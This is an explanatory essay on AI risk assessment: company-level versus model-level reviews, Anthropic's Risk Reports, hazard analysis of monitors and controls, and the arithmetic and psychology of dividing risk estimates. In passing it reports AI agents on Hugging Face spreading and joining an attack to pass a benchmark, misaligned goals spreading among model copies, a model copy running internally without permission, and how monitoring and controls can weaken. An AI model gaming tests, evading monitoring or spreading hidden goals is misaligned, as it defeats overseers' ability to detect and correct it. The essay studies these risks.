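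Brundage also thinks the phrase "the same system" has become too vague to be useful. OpenAI published several results for o3 because it performed differently with different amounts of computing power. It then used o3 in Deep Research, a product that it could change at any time. If OpenAI later sold a version with far more computing power, he says, any decision about whether to call it the same system would be arbitrary. A company, by contrast, has a legal identity and an address. But its legal boundary may not match the boundary of the risk, because contractors, cloud providers and business partners may all handle a model without belonging to the company that trained it.

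Brundage still wants individual systems assessed, because he doubts that an auditor can tell whether a company follows its policies without examining some of its products in detail. He proposes an *organisational safety case*, which would combine the safety cases for individual systems with evidence about the rest of the company. The company would account for how it uses its computing power, publish independent tests of its security, and show that someone would probably discover and correct a serious violation of its policies.

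### Entity-based regulation

Ball and Ramakrishnan applied a similar idea to regulation in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. *Entity-based regulation* places legal duties on the organisation that develops or deploys AI, whereas model-based regulation ties them to a particular model.

Goemans and colleagues describe what such duties could include. A company might have to set up a safety committee, give staff a way to report problems and make named people accountable for decisions. Stricter rules could require it to register with a regulator or get permission to operate. One advantage is that these duties can cover non-model gains. For example, a company could require an extra review before its staff let an existing model reason for much longer or connect it to a new scaffold.

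A regulator could use this approach while still requiring tests of individual models. Under it, a company would have duties that continue between releases, and could not end them by cancelling a launch.

### What Anthropic's Risk Reports cover

Anthropic already assesses a unit of this size voluntarily. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the risks of its "models and actions". Each report covers every model publicly available on a stated date. It must also cover an internal model if Anthropic has determined that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. This includes any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research.

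Anthropic's policy requires it to estimate, for each threat, the risk that remains after safeguards and to explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The company must also say when it considers a risk high in absolute terms, even if the company's own marginal contribution is small. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.

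Because of its wider boundary, the August 2026 report covered a model that assessments tied to product launches would have left out. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's most capable model as of 15 July, the report's coverage date, was unavailable to outsiders. The company called it Model 2 and considered it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said that it trains many exploratory models it does not intend to release.

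Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It later repeated the new rating in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and explained that recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The rating for the new models was therefore based partly on what had gone wrong with other models.

TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Tests of the public product would not have revealed this, because the fault was elsewhere. Finding it required checking every route by which people could reach the model.

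But Anthropic's rule for which internal models to include has gaps. It mentions only misalignment and automated research, so an internal model that is unusually good at biology does not have to be included for that reason alone. The rule also depends on what Anthropic has already concluded about the model. Before July, OpenAI might not have known that its persistent internal model was significantly riskier than the others. A company in the same position could follow the rule correctly and still leave such a model out.

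Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomed the coverage of internal models and wrote that no other leading developer explained its decisions in such a structured way. They were less satisfied with the checks on Anthropic's judgment. The company chooses its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to remove from the public version of its reports. Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model above a very high capability threshold and omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's oversight bodies, requests it. This is a serious weakness in a unit of analysis that is meant to reveal what companies hide. Brundage's Volkswagen problem applies at least as much to a company's account of itself as to a product it gives to testers.

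### Misalignment that appears during use

An assessment also has a boundary in time. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* criticises companies for assuming that a model will keep behaving during internal use as it did in tests beforehand.

Redwood considers misalignment that is too rare or too dependent on circumstances to appear in a test. A model might pursue harmful goals only when it has an unusually ambitious task and access to large amounts of computing power. Once one copy behaves this way, it could influence others through shared code, stored notes or the internet. A copy with a long-term goal would also have a reason to spread that goal, because more copies would then work towards it. All of this could happen without the model deceiving its testers, since the goal might not exist during the test.

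xAI's chatbot Grok is a mild precedent. For a time it often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X, and Redwood believes the behaviour spread while Grok was in use. Redwood thinks a serious version is still quite unlikely with current models, but that such spread is the most plausible way for a model to become consistently hostile in the near future.

Redwood compared companies' publications and found that those from Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Meta contained no analysis of this risk for the models in question. Anthropic did analyse it for Mythos Preview, arguing that the model was not careful or strategic enough to get around internal monitoring. Redwood largely agreed, but expected the argument to stop working soon as models improve. It also complained that Anthropic did not mention the danger again when estimating the overall risk. It recommended that Anthropic treat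 this kind of spread as a separate route to harm and consider whether a model's motives would remain stable throughout its use.

The Hugging Face incident supports part of this argument. Plans and working habits spread between agents through messages, and most of the agents on the board eventually joined an attack that probably few of them would have started. However, their goal was to pass a benchmark, not to gain lasting influence, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The incident is therefore evidence that bad behaviour can spread during use, but much weaker evidence that long-term hostile goals would spread the same way.

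### A hazard analysis of a whole developer

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) takes a whole company as the unit of analysis. It tries three methods from other safety-critical industries on an imaginary AI developer whose engineers use a coding agent. The developer's controls are based on public documents from real companies. The paper defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

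They rejected several common methods, such as fault trees, because these trace an accident back to the failure of a part. They also chose not to calculate probabilities, because there is no record of catastrophic cases and no accepted way to divide the path to a catastrophe into measurable steps.

| Method | What it examines | Example of a hazard or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Early concept analysis (STECA) | Whether the published rules are complete | Nobody is named as having the authority to pause or restrict a deployment |
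| Process analysis (STPA) | How instructions and feedback could fail | A command to stop the agent arrives too late |
| Functional resonance analysis (FRAM) | How ordinary work could weaken good controls | Permissions, alerts and reviews all become looser together |

Using the first method, Carlucci and colleagues raised about 50 points on the completeness or consistency of the published rules. Companies described access controls and monitoring in some detail, but seldom said who kept the underlying policies up to date. The documents named someone who could expand a deployment before an audit, but nobody who could reduce it. The companies may have such people, but an outsider can't confirm this.

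The second method comes from the same school of safety engineering as Leveson's work. Carlucci and colleagues used it to look for cases in which every part does its job and the result is still unsafe. For example, a monitor may correctly detect dangerous behaviour and a manager may correctly decide to stop the agent, but the decision may take too long. If an agent makes ten changes a minute and an alert takes 30 minutes to reach anyone, the agent will have made 300 changes before a person sees the first warning. Testing the agent or the monitor's accuracy would not reveal this problem.

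With functional resonance analysis, they identified four ways in which controls could weaken during normal work:

- Staff may grant more exceptions, remove alerts that rarely find anything and keep the same number of reviewers as the amount of code grows.
- The company may replace the model overnight while its monitoring is still set up for the previous one.
- The agent's code and tests may gradually become the standard by which people judge its later work.
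- Reviewers may read the agent's explanation along with its code and check whether the two agree, instead of judging the code independently.

Safeguards that fail together can lose most of the benefit of having several. Suppose a company has three checks that each miss 10% of dangerous changes, and their mistakes are independent. Only 1 dangerous change in 1,000 gets past all three. If each check later misses 30%, and they all miss the same changes, 300 in 1,000 get through. Someone who examined the checks separately would see each one miss three times as many dangerous changes, but 300 times as many would be getting past all three.

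These findings are possibilities that were not observed at a real company. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank them by likelihood or severity because the necessary data are not public, and they say that other analysts might reach different results from the same documents. They also used language models to suggest some of the scenarios. Functional resonance analysis assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to defeat the controls, which was not true of the Hugging Face agents. Analysts who draw a wider boundary also still need to choose the right parts within it, because the process analysis treats the coding agent as a single controller and so would not by itself reveal the danger of hundreds of agents exchanging messages.

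The most useful recommendation is to measure whether controls keep working. A company could report how long it takes to respond to an alert, how many exceptions it has granted and how much code each reviewer has to check. It would give the full figures to a confidential auditor and publish only summaries, since the details could help an attacker.

### Objections to assessing the organisation

Goemans and colleagues point out that an organisation is a poor unit for open-weight models, because the developer's committees and monitoring do not cover the copies that other people run. Those people may be in many countries and belong to no organisation. A regulator can still examine how the developer decided to publish the model, but will learn little from this about how the model is later used.

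Licensing could also give large companies an advantage. If a licence costs $10 million a year in staff and audits, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $20 billion a year and 20% for one with $50 million. Anthropic's policy says regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. Doing so would reduce the advantage, but an exempt company could still release something dangerous, especially if it builds on another company's open model.

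The third objection is that companies may concentrate on paperwork. A safety committee can meet every month without changing a decision. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but its policy limits the review to whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the outcomes were good. The measurements that Carlucci and colleagues recommend would help, because a long delay in responding to alerts is harder to hide behind a well-written policy. But staff could still close alerts quickly without investigating them.

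A result for a whole company also loses detail about its models. A hospital choosing between two Claude models learns little from a rating of "low" for everything Anthropic runs. One model might account for nearly all the risk, and the overall rating would not show which. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring evidence for each model in a Risk Report, but the company may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Whether two models are similar enough may depend on the threat, as it does for Fable and Mythos.

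In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic assessed its AI systems together. Two months later, it published a separate report on whether a single model, Mythos Preview, might take harmful actions on its own. One of the routes it examined was a copy of the model running inside the company without permission. A report on a single model can therefore cover some organisational risks if the assessor includes the company's own use of the model.

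## What happens to a risk estimate when it is divided into parts

Assessors can recover the detail missing from a company-wide rating by dividing the risk into parts, estimating each one and combining the results. How they should combine them depends on how the parts are related. Some parts are alternative *routes* to harm, any one of which is enough. For example, a criminal might get into a bank's network by phishing an employee, buying a stolen password or exploiting a flaw in the website. Other parts are *steps* on a single route, all of which must succeed. Once inside, the criminal still has to find valuable data, copy it and send it out.

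Each extra route raises the total risk, while each extra step lowers the chance that a route succeeds.

### Routes to harm

Suppose a developer releases a product only if every route to catastrophe has less than a 1% chance of succeeding in a year. Its assessors identify ten routes and estimate 0.9% for each, so every route passes. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

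1 − 0.991¹⁰ ≈ 8.6%.

To keep the total at 1%, the developer would have to hold each route to about 0.1%. A limit on each route is therefore much weaker than the same limit on the whole product, and it weakens as the list of routes grows, whether or not anyone lengthens the list on purpose. The same arithmetic applies to a series of releases that each add a small risk.

The total also depends on whether the routes tend to succeed together. If all ten depend on the theft of the model's weights, and every route succeeds once a thief has them, the total is only 0.9%. If no two can succeed in the same year, it is 9%. In general,

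largest *pᵢ* ≤ *P*(at least one) ≤ Σ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the chance that route *i* succeeds.

Expected harm is simpler because it does not depend on how the routes are related, as long as the harms add up. If each successful route causes 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 10 × 0.009 × 100 = 9 units. The relationship between the routes still affects how the harm is spread. When the routes exclude each other, there is a 9% chance of losing 100 units, and when they all succeed together, there is a 0.9% chance of losing 1,000. An insurer with large reserves might treat these as equal, but a government worried about a disaster it could not recover from should not.

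### Steps on one route

For steps, the assessor multiplies probabilities, and each one has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded:

*P*(all) = *P*(*s*₁) × *P*(*s*₂ given *s*₁) × *P*(*s*₃ given *s*₁ and *s*₂) × …

Assessors can easily forget that the probability for each step should be conditional on success at the earlier steps. Suppose testers find that half of all attackers can complete each of five steps. Multiplying the five figures gives 3.1%, which is correct only if completing the earlier steps doesn't change an attacker's chance of completing the next. In the table, the average success rate for each step stays at 50% and only the mix of attackers changes.

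| Who the attackers are | Chance of completing all five steps |
|---|---|
| Each step is an independent coin toss for everyone | 3.1% |
| Half succeed at each step 80% of the time, the other half 20% | 16.4% |
| One skill decides every step, and half of the attackers have it | 50% |

In the middle case, an attacker who has completed four steps has about an 80% chance of completing the fifth, because nearly everyone who gets that far is skilled. Testers who recruit different people for each step would miss this, so they would have to follow the same people through the whole sequence.

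Small improvements at every step can combine into a large one overall. If AI raises the chance of success at each of five independent steps from 20% to 40%, the chance of completing all five rises 32-fold, from 0.032% to about 1%. A tester who looked at only one step would report a doubling.

If one step is impossible, the overall chance of success is zero, however much AI helps with the others. A step that is very hard but possible keeps the absolute risk low without reducing the relative increase. If AI doubles the chance of success at four steps and the fifth stays at 1%, the overall chance becomes 16 times as high, but it rises only from 0.0016% to 0.026%. An assessor who reports only "16 times" or only "0.026%" leaves out something the reader needs. The absolute risk also stays low only while the fifth step remains hard. An attacker who can hire someone to do that step benefits from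 all the other improvements at once.

### A laboratory trial measured two ways

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) report results for both single tasks and a whole sequence. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. The tasks together represent reverse genetics, a way of producing a virus from copied genetic material. The models had no significant effect on completing the laboratory procedure.

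About four participants with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with about five of those with only the internet (6.6%). But the group with language models had the higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. None of these differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

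The result for the sequence comes closest to measuring what matters for risk, which is whether novices can do the whole job. It is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but too few people finished for it to be good evidence about smaller effects. By a standard approximation, four finishers with AI and five without is compatible with AI multiplying the completion rate by anything from about 0.2 to 2.8.

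The task estimate uses much more of the data and can indicate where AI might be starting to help, but it can't replace the missing information about the sequence. If someone assumed five independent tasks and raised 1.4 to the fifth power, they would get a gain of about 5.4. The same calculation with the ends of the interval gives a range from 0.2 to more than 120. Even the figure of 5.4 would be unjustified, because the same people attempted several tasks, and AI can't double the success rate at a task that most novices already complete.

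The models in the trial are now more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence about newer ones such as Mythos 5. The trial's design is still useful because the same participants can produce results for each task and for the whole sequence.

### Quantitative models of cyberattacks

Nobody can run a randomised trial of ransomware attacks on real companies, so researchers led by SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, estimated the parts of such attacks and combined them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes.

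One risk estimate divides an attack's chance of success into steps taken from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. In its example, a criminal group of about ten people attacks small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware, without useful help from AI. Nine steps have an uncertain outcome. Getting in has a 60% chance of success, running malicious code 50%, gaining higher privileges 70%, and the other six between 65% and 90%. Although no single step looks like a serious obstacle, the chance of completing all nine is only 6.4%. With ten such groups, 200 attempts each and about $0.8 million of damage per success, the expected harm is around $102 million a year.

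Some steps can succeed in more than one way, so the models use three rules for combining techniques. Suppose an attacker has two independent techniques for gaining higher privileges, and each works half the time.

| Rule | Meaning | Chance that the step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Both techniques have to work | 25% |
| OR | The attacker can try both, and one is enough | 75% |
| CHOICE | One is enough, but the attacker can try only one | 50% |

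A single step can therefore contain small routes of its own, and labelling an OR as a CHOICE would understate it by a third.

Each scenario takes the form of a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities affect the probability of others. The method accounts for interactions between the parts in three ways. First, the experts estimated each step on the assumption that the previous one had succeeded, which is enough if reaching a step means having passed all the earlier ones. Second, the AI's score on a hacking benchmark feeds into many parts of the network, so a more capable AI can raise the number of attackers, their speed and their success together. Third, the researchers ran many simulations and took all the values in each run from one expert, which kept a pessimist's estimates together.

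Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate five different experts. They estimated that the best AI of October 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. They call the numbers illustrative and advise against basing decisions on them.

On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Murray and colleagues report that, as a result, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten, even though they agreed on most of the parts.

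Small changes also compound in the two scenarios where AI appeared to lower the risk. The simulated experts thought AI tools might slow down or mislead some capable attackers, so they lowered several factors slightly. If an expert lowers each of four factors by 10%, the total falls by about a third. Murray and colleagues suspect part of the drop was an artefact, because the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline and cut off its high values. Uncertainty compounds in the same way. For the ransomware scenario with AI, the simulated experts' estimates ranged from about $9 million a year at the 5th percentile to $1.7 billion at the 95th.

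The models also treat each step as either a success or a failure, so a break-in that works but leaves evidence for investigators counts as a full success. They assume that defenders do not adapt and that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, which makes the result an estimate of inherent risk. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying this estimate by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. This would be simple, but attackers who can get past them are probably also better at the other steps, and an average would miss this.

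The nine scenarios do not add up to the total risk of cyberattack either. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), counts 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack in its examples. Many are unrealistic or nearly identical, but a sum over nine scenarios would still omit combinations that an attacker might use.

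Listing every combination of capabilities would not solve this, because there are too many. A short online post, *A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities*, proposes asking which risks each combination of an AI's cognitive capabilities could enable, using a list of 15 to 50 capabilities. Fifteen capabilities have 32,767 combinations, and fifty have about a quadrillion. Assessors have to choose which combinations to examine, and using scenarios at least makes their choices visible.

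### Adding the parts of a system

The cyber models divide a sequence of events. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide the AI system itself. Their proposed monitoring method treats the total risk *R* as a sum of risks from the training data, the hardware and the model:

*R* ≈ *R*(data) + *R*(hardware) + *R*(model).

Each part has its own budget, and the system stays within acceptable limits only if no part exceeds its budget. Suppose the budgets are 3, 3 and 4 units, and the estimated risks are 5, 1 and 1. The total of 7 is below the combined budget of 10, but the first part, the data, exceeds its budget, so the monitor would try to restrict how the system uses the data. This gives an operator something specific to do, which a single total would not.

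Risk is hard to divide among components because harm often needs several of them at once. Suppose a dataset on pathogens is harmless with a weak model, and a strong model is harmless without the dataset, but the strong model and the dataset together create 10 units of risk. Removing either one removes all 10 units, so by that test each contributes 10, and the contributions add up to twice the actual risk. An assessor could instead assign 5 to each, or all 10 to either, but the system's behaviour would not show which split is right.

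Banerjee and Raju describe the sum as a working allocation for diagnosis and budgeting. They do not claim that the components are causally independent or that anyone could identify their separate effects from behaviour alone. In their method, the assessor's rating procedure determines how interactions are divided among the three parts. They also call the three-part version a deliberately restricted first approximation, to which assessors could add human oversight, outside tools or interactions among several AI systems. Without such additions, the risk from the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have to be assigned to data, hardware or model, although much of it came from the agents' messages to each other.

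When the factors multiply, there is a more principled way to divide an increase among them. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so Murray and colleagues assign each factor a share in proportion to the logarithm of its own change. If AI doubles the number of attackers and makes success eight times as likely, harm rises 16-fold, and the two factors account for 25% and 75% of the increase. Using this method, they found that no single factor drove the increase across all nine scenarios. However, these shares don't measure how much harm a defender could prevent. In this example, reducing the number of attackers to zero would prevent all the harm, even though that factor accounts for only 25% of the increase.

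### How division changes people's estimates

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that an expert's beliefs about a risk often change depending on how it is divided. The arithmetic so far does not account for this.

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. The full diagram had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants gave the seventh branch 7.8% on average. Another group saw the diagram without the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, to which the first group had given a combined 39%. The second group should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put 14% there and gave most of the missing share to the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics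 also failed to allow enough for what was missing. In another experiment, dividing one branch into two made people consider it more important.

A risk report that lists biology, cyberattack and autonomy may have the same effect. Readers, and probably the assessors, will tend to give too little weight to whatever the list omits, and adding a line for "other risks" will only partly correct this.

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler found that naming the parts of an event can also raise the total probability people assign to it. They asked students about the cause of death of a randomly chosen American. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave it 58%, while the answers of those who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately added up to 73%. Naming heart disease and cancer gave people more reasons to consider them likely. The higher totals were not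 always more accurate. For natural causes, the total moved closer to the true figure of about 92%, but for unnatural causes, naming specific causes raised it from 32% to 53%, when the true figure was about 8%.

Fox and Clemen studied what happens when an analyst gives people a complete set of categories and asks for a probability for each. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), they report five studies in which answers leaned towards equal shares for all the categories listed. They suggest that people start from an even split and then adjust too little. This is called *partition dependence*, and a simple version of it is

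*judged* = *λ*/*n* + (1 − *λ*)*p*,

where *n* is the number of categories, *p* is what the person would say without the bias, and *λ* is the strength of the pull towards equality.

Suppose an expert believes there is a 10% chance that the next serious AI incident will involve a power grid, and *λ* is 0.4. If asked to divide 100% between "power grid" and "anything else", the expert would give "power grid" 26%. If power grids were one of five categories, the expert would give them 14%. The analyst has nearly halved the estimate by adding categories, without giving the expert any new information. Fox and Clemen found that people who knew more about a subject showed less of this bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed some. The bias is a particular concern for AI because few people have much experience of the events they are estimating.

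### The multiple-stage fallacy

Dividing a risk into routes tends to raise people's estimates, but dividing one route into steps can lower them if people hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%. The best-known dispute about this in AI concerns a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 from the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the ones before it.

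| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do very great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
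| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that the method committed the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term for arguments that make an event look unlikely by listing many stages and giving each a moderate probability. Soares's estimate for the same outcome was above 77%.

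The standard example is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast, which described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Giving him a 50% chance at each stage produced a total of about 2%. Trump won, and although one success does not prove the estimate wrong, the reasoning had a flaw that would have been visible at the time. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably much stronger than he first appeared, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. The same reasoning applies to the attackers with mixed skills in the earlier example.

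Carlsmith avoided the simplest version of this mistake by stating that each premise assumed the earlier ones. But people may still be unable to fully imagine a world in which four uncertain premises have turned out true, and so may not revise the probability of the fifth far enough. Small errors in the individual probabilities can greatly change the overall estimate. Raising each of the first five by 10 percentage points brings it to about 12%, and lowering each by the same amount brings it to about 2%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

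The six premises also describe only one kind of route, so the 5% estimate doesn't cover every way AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In a 2022 post, Soares argued that such scenarios are disjunctive, meaning there are many ways to fail, and that a good outcome needs many things to go right. But his framing is open to the same bias in reverse, because listing the steps to an outcome makes that outcome look unlikely. If survival needs five things and a cautious forecaster gives each of them 60%, the chance of survival is about 8% and the chance of disaster is 92%.

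The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a low product, but it doesn't support any particular higher number. Forecasters can check their estimates by merging some of the steps. Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises multiply to about 10%. A forecaster might accept those three figures but, when asked directly, give a 30% chance that AI built under such incentives would permanently disempower humanity. These estimates contradict each other, so the forecaster has to decide which one rests on better reasons, and it may not be the one with more parts.

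### When division helps

Dividing an estimate is most useful when there is better evidence about the parts than about the whole. Many companies have records of how often intruders get past the first machine they infect, and these can inform part of an estimate for AI-enabled attacks that have not happened yet. Experts can also check a small claim more easily than a total. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them, before sending it to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This was a test of one person, but a single figure for annual harm would have given him much less to object to.

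Dividing a risk estimate also helps when different people can act on different parts. If most of the risk comes from one step, a bank can strengthen its defences there and an AI developer can test for the skill that step requires.

Dividing an estimate helps less when experts have to describe a mechanism they do not know. A security analyst may know roughly how often state hackers get into a defended network, but not which technique they will use next year. Murray and colleagues recommend leaving such a step whole, because experts who estimate narrow parts may each imagine a different attack, and their combined answers may not describe any real one. They also avoid steps whose failure an earlier step already covers, and steps that are useful but unnecessary, since multiplying by those lowers the total for no reason.

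Dividing a risk estimate by the internal parts of a model works poorly. An engineer can calculate the reliability of a power network from the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that neural networks cannot be separated into such components, and that an AI system can fail in ways nobody anticipated. It instead divides the path from the system to the harm, and uses broad bands of likelihood and severity rather than exact probabilities, which is sensible when a few small changes can move the total by a factor of ten.

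The effort required from experts limits how finely assessors can divide a risk estimate. For the ransomware scenario alone, each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability, or 50 sets of figures, and then revise them. SaferAI's researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. A longer list of steps would have meant more work for the same few people, who would probably have given each answer less thought.

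An assessor who divides a risk should report whether the parts are routes or steps, what could make them succeed or fail together, and which routes the list omits. It also helps to ask a second group of experts to estimate the total before they see the parts. If the parts combine to 2% and the second group estimates 20%, the assessor should look for a missing route or a shared cause before publishing either number. Any limit on acceptable risk should apply to the combined figure, because an AI product with ten risks of 0.9% can be unsafe even if each risk looks safe alone.

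## Baselines and denominators in risk metrics

An assessor who has combined the parts of a risk into one figure still has to decide what to compare it with and what to divide it by. The same chatbot might contribute to 150 frauds a year, add 5 a year to those that rival products already make possible, and contribute to one fraud per 2 million queries. These figures use different units of analysis: everything people do with the product, the change its release makes, and a single query.

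The *baseline* is what the assessor compares a risk with, and the *denominator* is what they divide it by. Many published figures leave one or both unstated.

### What marginal risk measures

Banerjee and Raju define risk as the expected harm from an AI system's behaviour over a stated period. If *p*(*ω*) is the probability of an outcome *ω* and *h*(*ω*) is the harm it does, then

*R* = Σ *p*(*ω*) *h*(*ω*).

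Marginal risk is the difference between two such totals, one for the world with the release and one for the baseline world without it:

*M* = *R*(baseline + release) − *R*(baseline).

The baseline includes attackers' other tools and the defences they face, so *M* can change while the model stays the same. Suppose a criminal group has a 12% chance of breaking into a hospital's network with the help of a new model. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

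| What the group would otherwise use | Chance of success without the new model | Increase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 10 percentage points | 6 |
| Models from 2023 | 3% | 9 percentage points | 4 |
| The developer's previous model | 8% | 4 percentage points | 1.5 |
| A competitor's current model | 11% | 1 percentage point | 1.09 |

The developer could truthfully report that its model makes success six times as likely, or that it adds a single percentage point.

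In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues used a no-AI baseline for their nine cyberattack scenarios, so they could start from historical records of attacks. Those records will become less useful as fewer attackers work without AI. In the companion methodology paper, Murray and colleagues note that loss of control has no such baseline. People cannot lose control of an AI that does not exist, so all of that risk counts as marginal risk.

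The previous model is a convenient baseline for identifying what has changed since the last release, but it leaves out whatever that release added. A baseline set at a fixed date avoids this problem. However, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) points out, threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a baseline from 2023 does not reflect those changes.

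An organisation that replaces an existing process with AI can use the old process as its baseline. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose this in *MARIA* for cases where nobody can check the answers from either, perhaps because outcomes take years to appear. The comparison can show that the AI does no worse than the old process, but not that the old process was safe. Chen and colleagues observe that people consider many long-standing systems safe only by convention.

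Whatever the baseline, a ratio alone is a poor guide to how much harm a release adds. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, therefore want developers to state increases in absolute terms. Their example is that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In a country where heart attacks kill 100,000 people a year and sharks kill two, the first rise means 5,000 more deaths a year and the second one more every ten years.

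### The case for marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for marginal risk in AI in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked how much open-weight models add to the risk of misuse beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. A test showing that a model can explain how a virus spreads is weak evidence of danger if a library book explains it just as well.

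"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation and biological weapons, and found that most past studies did not clearly assess the marginal risk of open models. The paper offers this as an explanation for why the debate had become so contentious. One researcher might look only at what a model can do and another only at how well existing defences work, and each could reach a reasonable conclusion about a different part of the problem.

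Their framework, as summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), has six steps:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that exist without open models.
4. Give evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

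For phone scams that use a cloned voice, an assessor would first specify who the scammers and victims are, then find out how much money victims already lose and how many transfers banks already stop. A comparison of scammers with and without the open model would be informative only after that. The fifth step could change the verdict, because the added risk may last only a few months if banks can respond by calling customers back on a known number.

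Kapoor and colleagues found that the evidence of marginal risk was weak for several kinds of misuse, but they were writing about models such as Llama 2, so that finding has little bearing on models released in 2026. Their criticism of method still applies, since Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) find in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most evaluations still do not compare models with these baselines systematically.

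Tse and colleagues, from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommend testing an open model most intensively if it exceeds the best closed models, and more lightly if it is well below them. This rations effort sensibly, but developers can later withdraw the closed models used as the baseline or make them safer. Anthropic, for example, withdrew Fable 5 within weeks of its launch and brought it back with a better filter. Suppose a closed model and a new open model would each enable the same 10 units of harm, so the open release adds almost nothing. If the closed developer then improves its filters and cuts the harm its model enables to 1 unit, the open model now adds 9 units, and its developer cannot undo the release.

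### A series of small increases

A baseline that moves with each release can hide a large rise in risk. If ten releases each add 10% to the previous level, then after *n* releases

*Rₙ* = *R*₀ × 1.1ⁿ,

and after all ten the risk is about 2.6 times its starting level.

| Release | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% |
| Fifth | 10% | 61% |
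| Tenth | 10% | 159% |

All ten releases would pass a rule that lets each one add at most 10%, but the fifth would fail a rule that caps the total rise at 50% over a fixed starting point.

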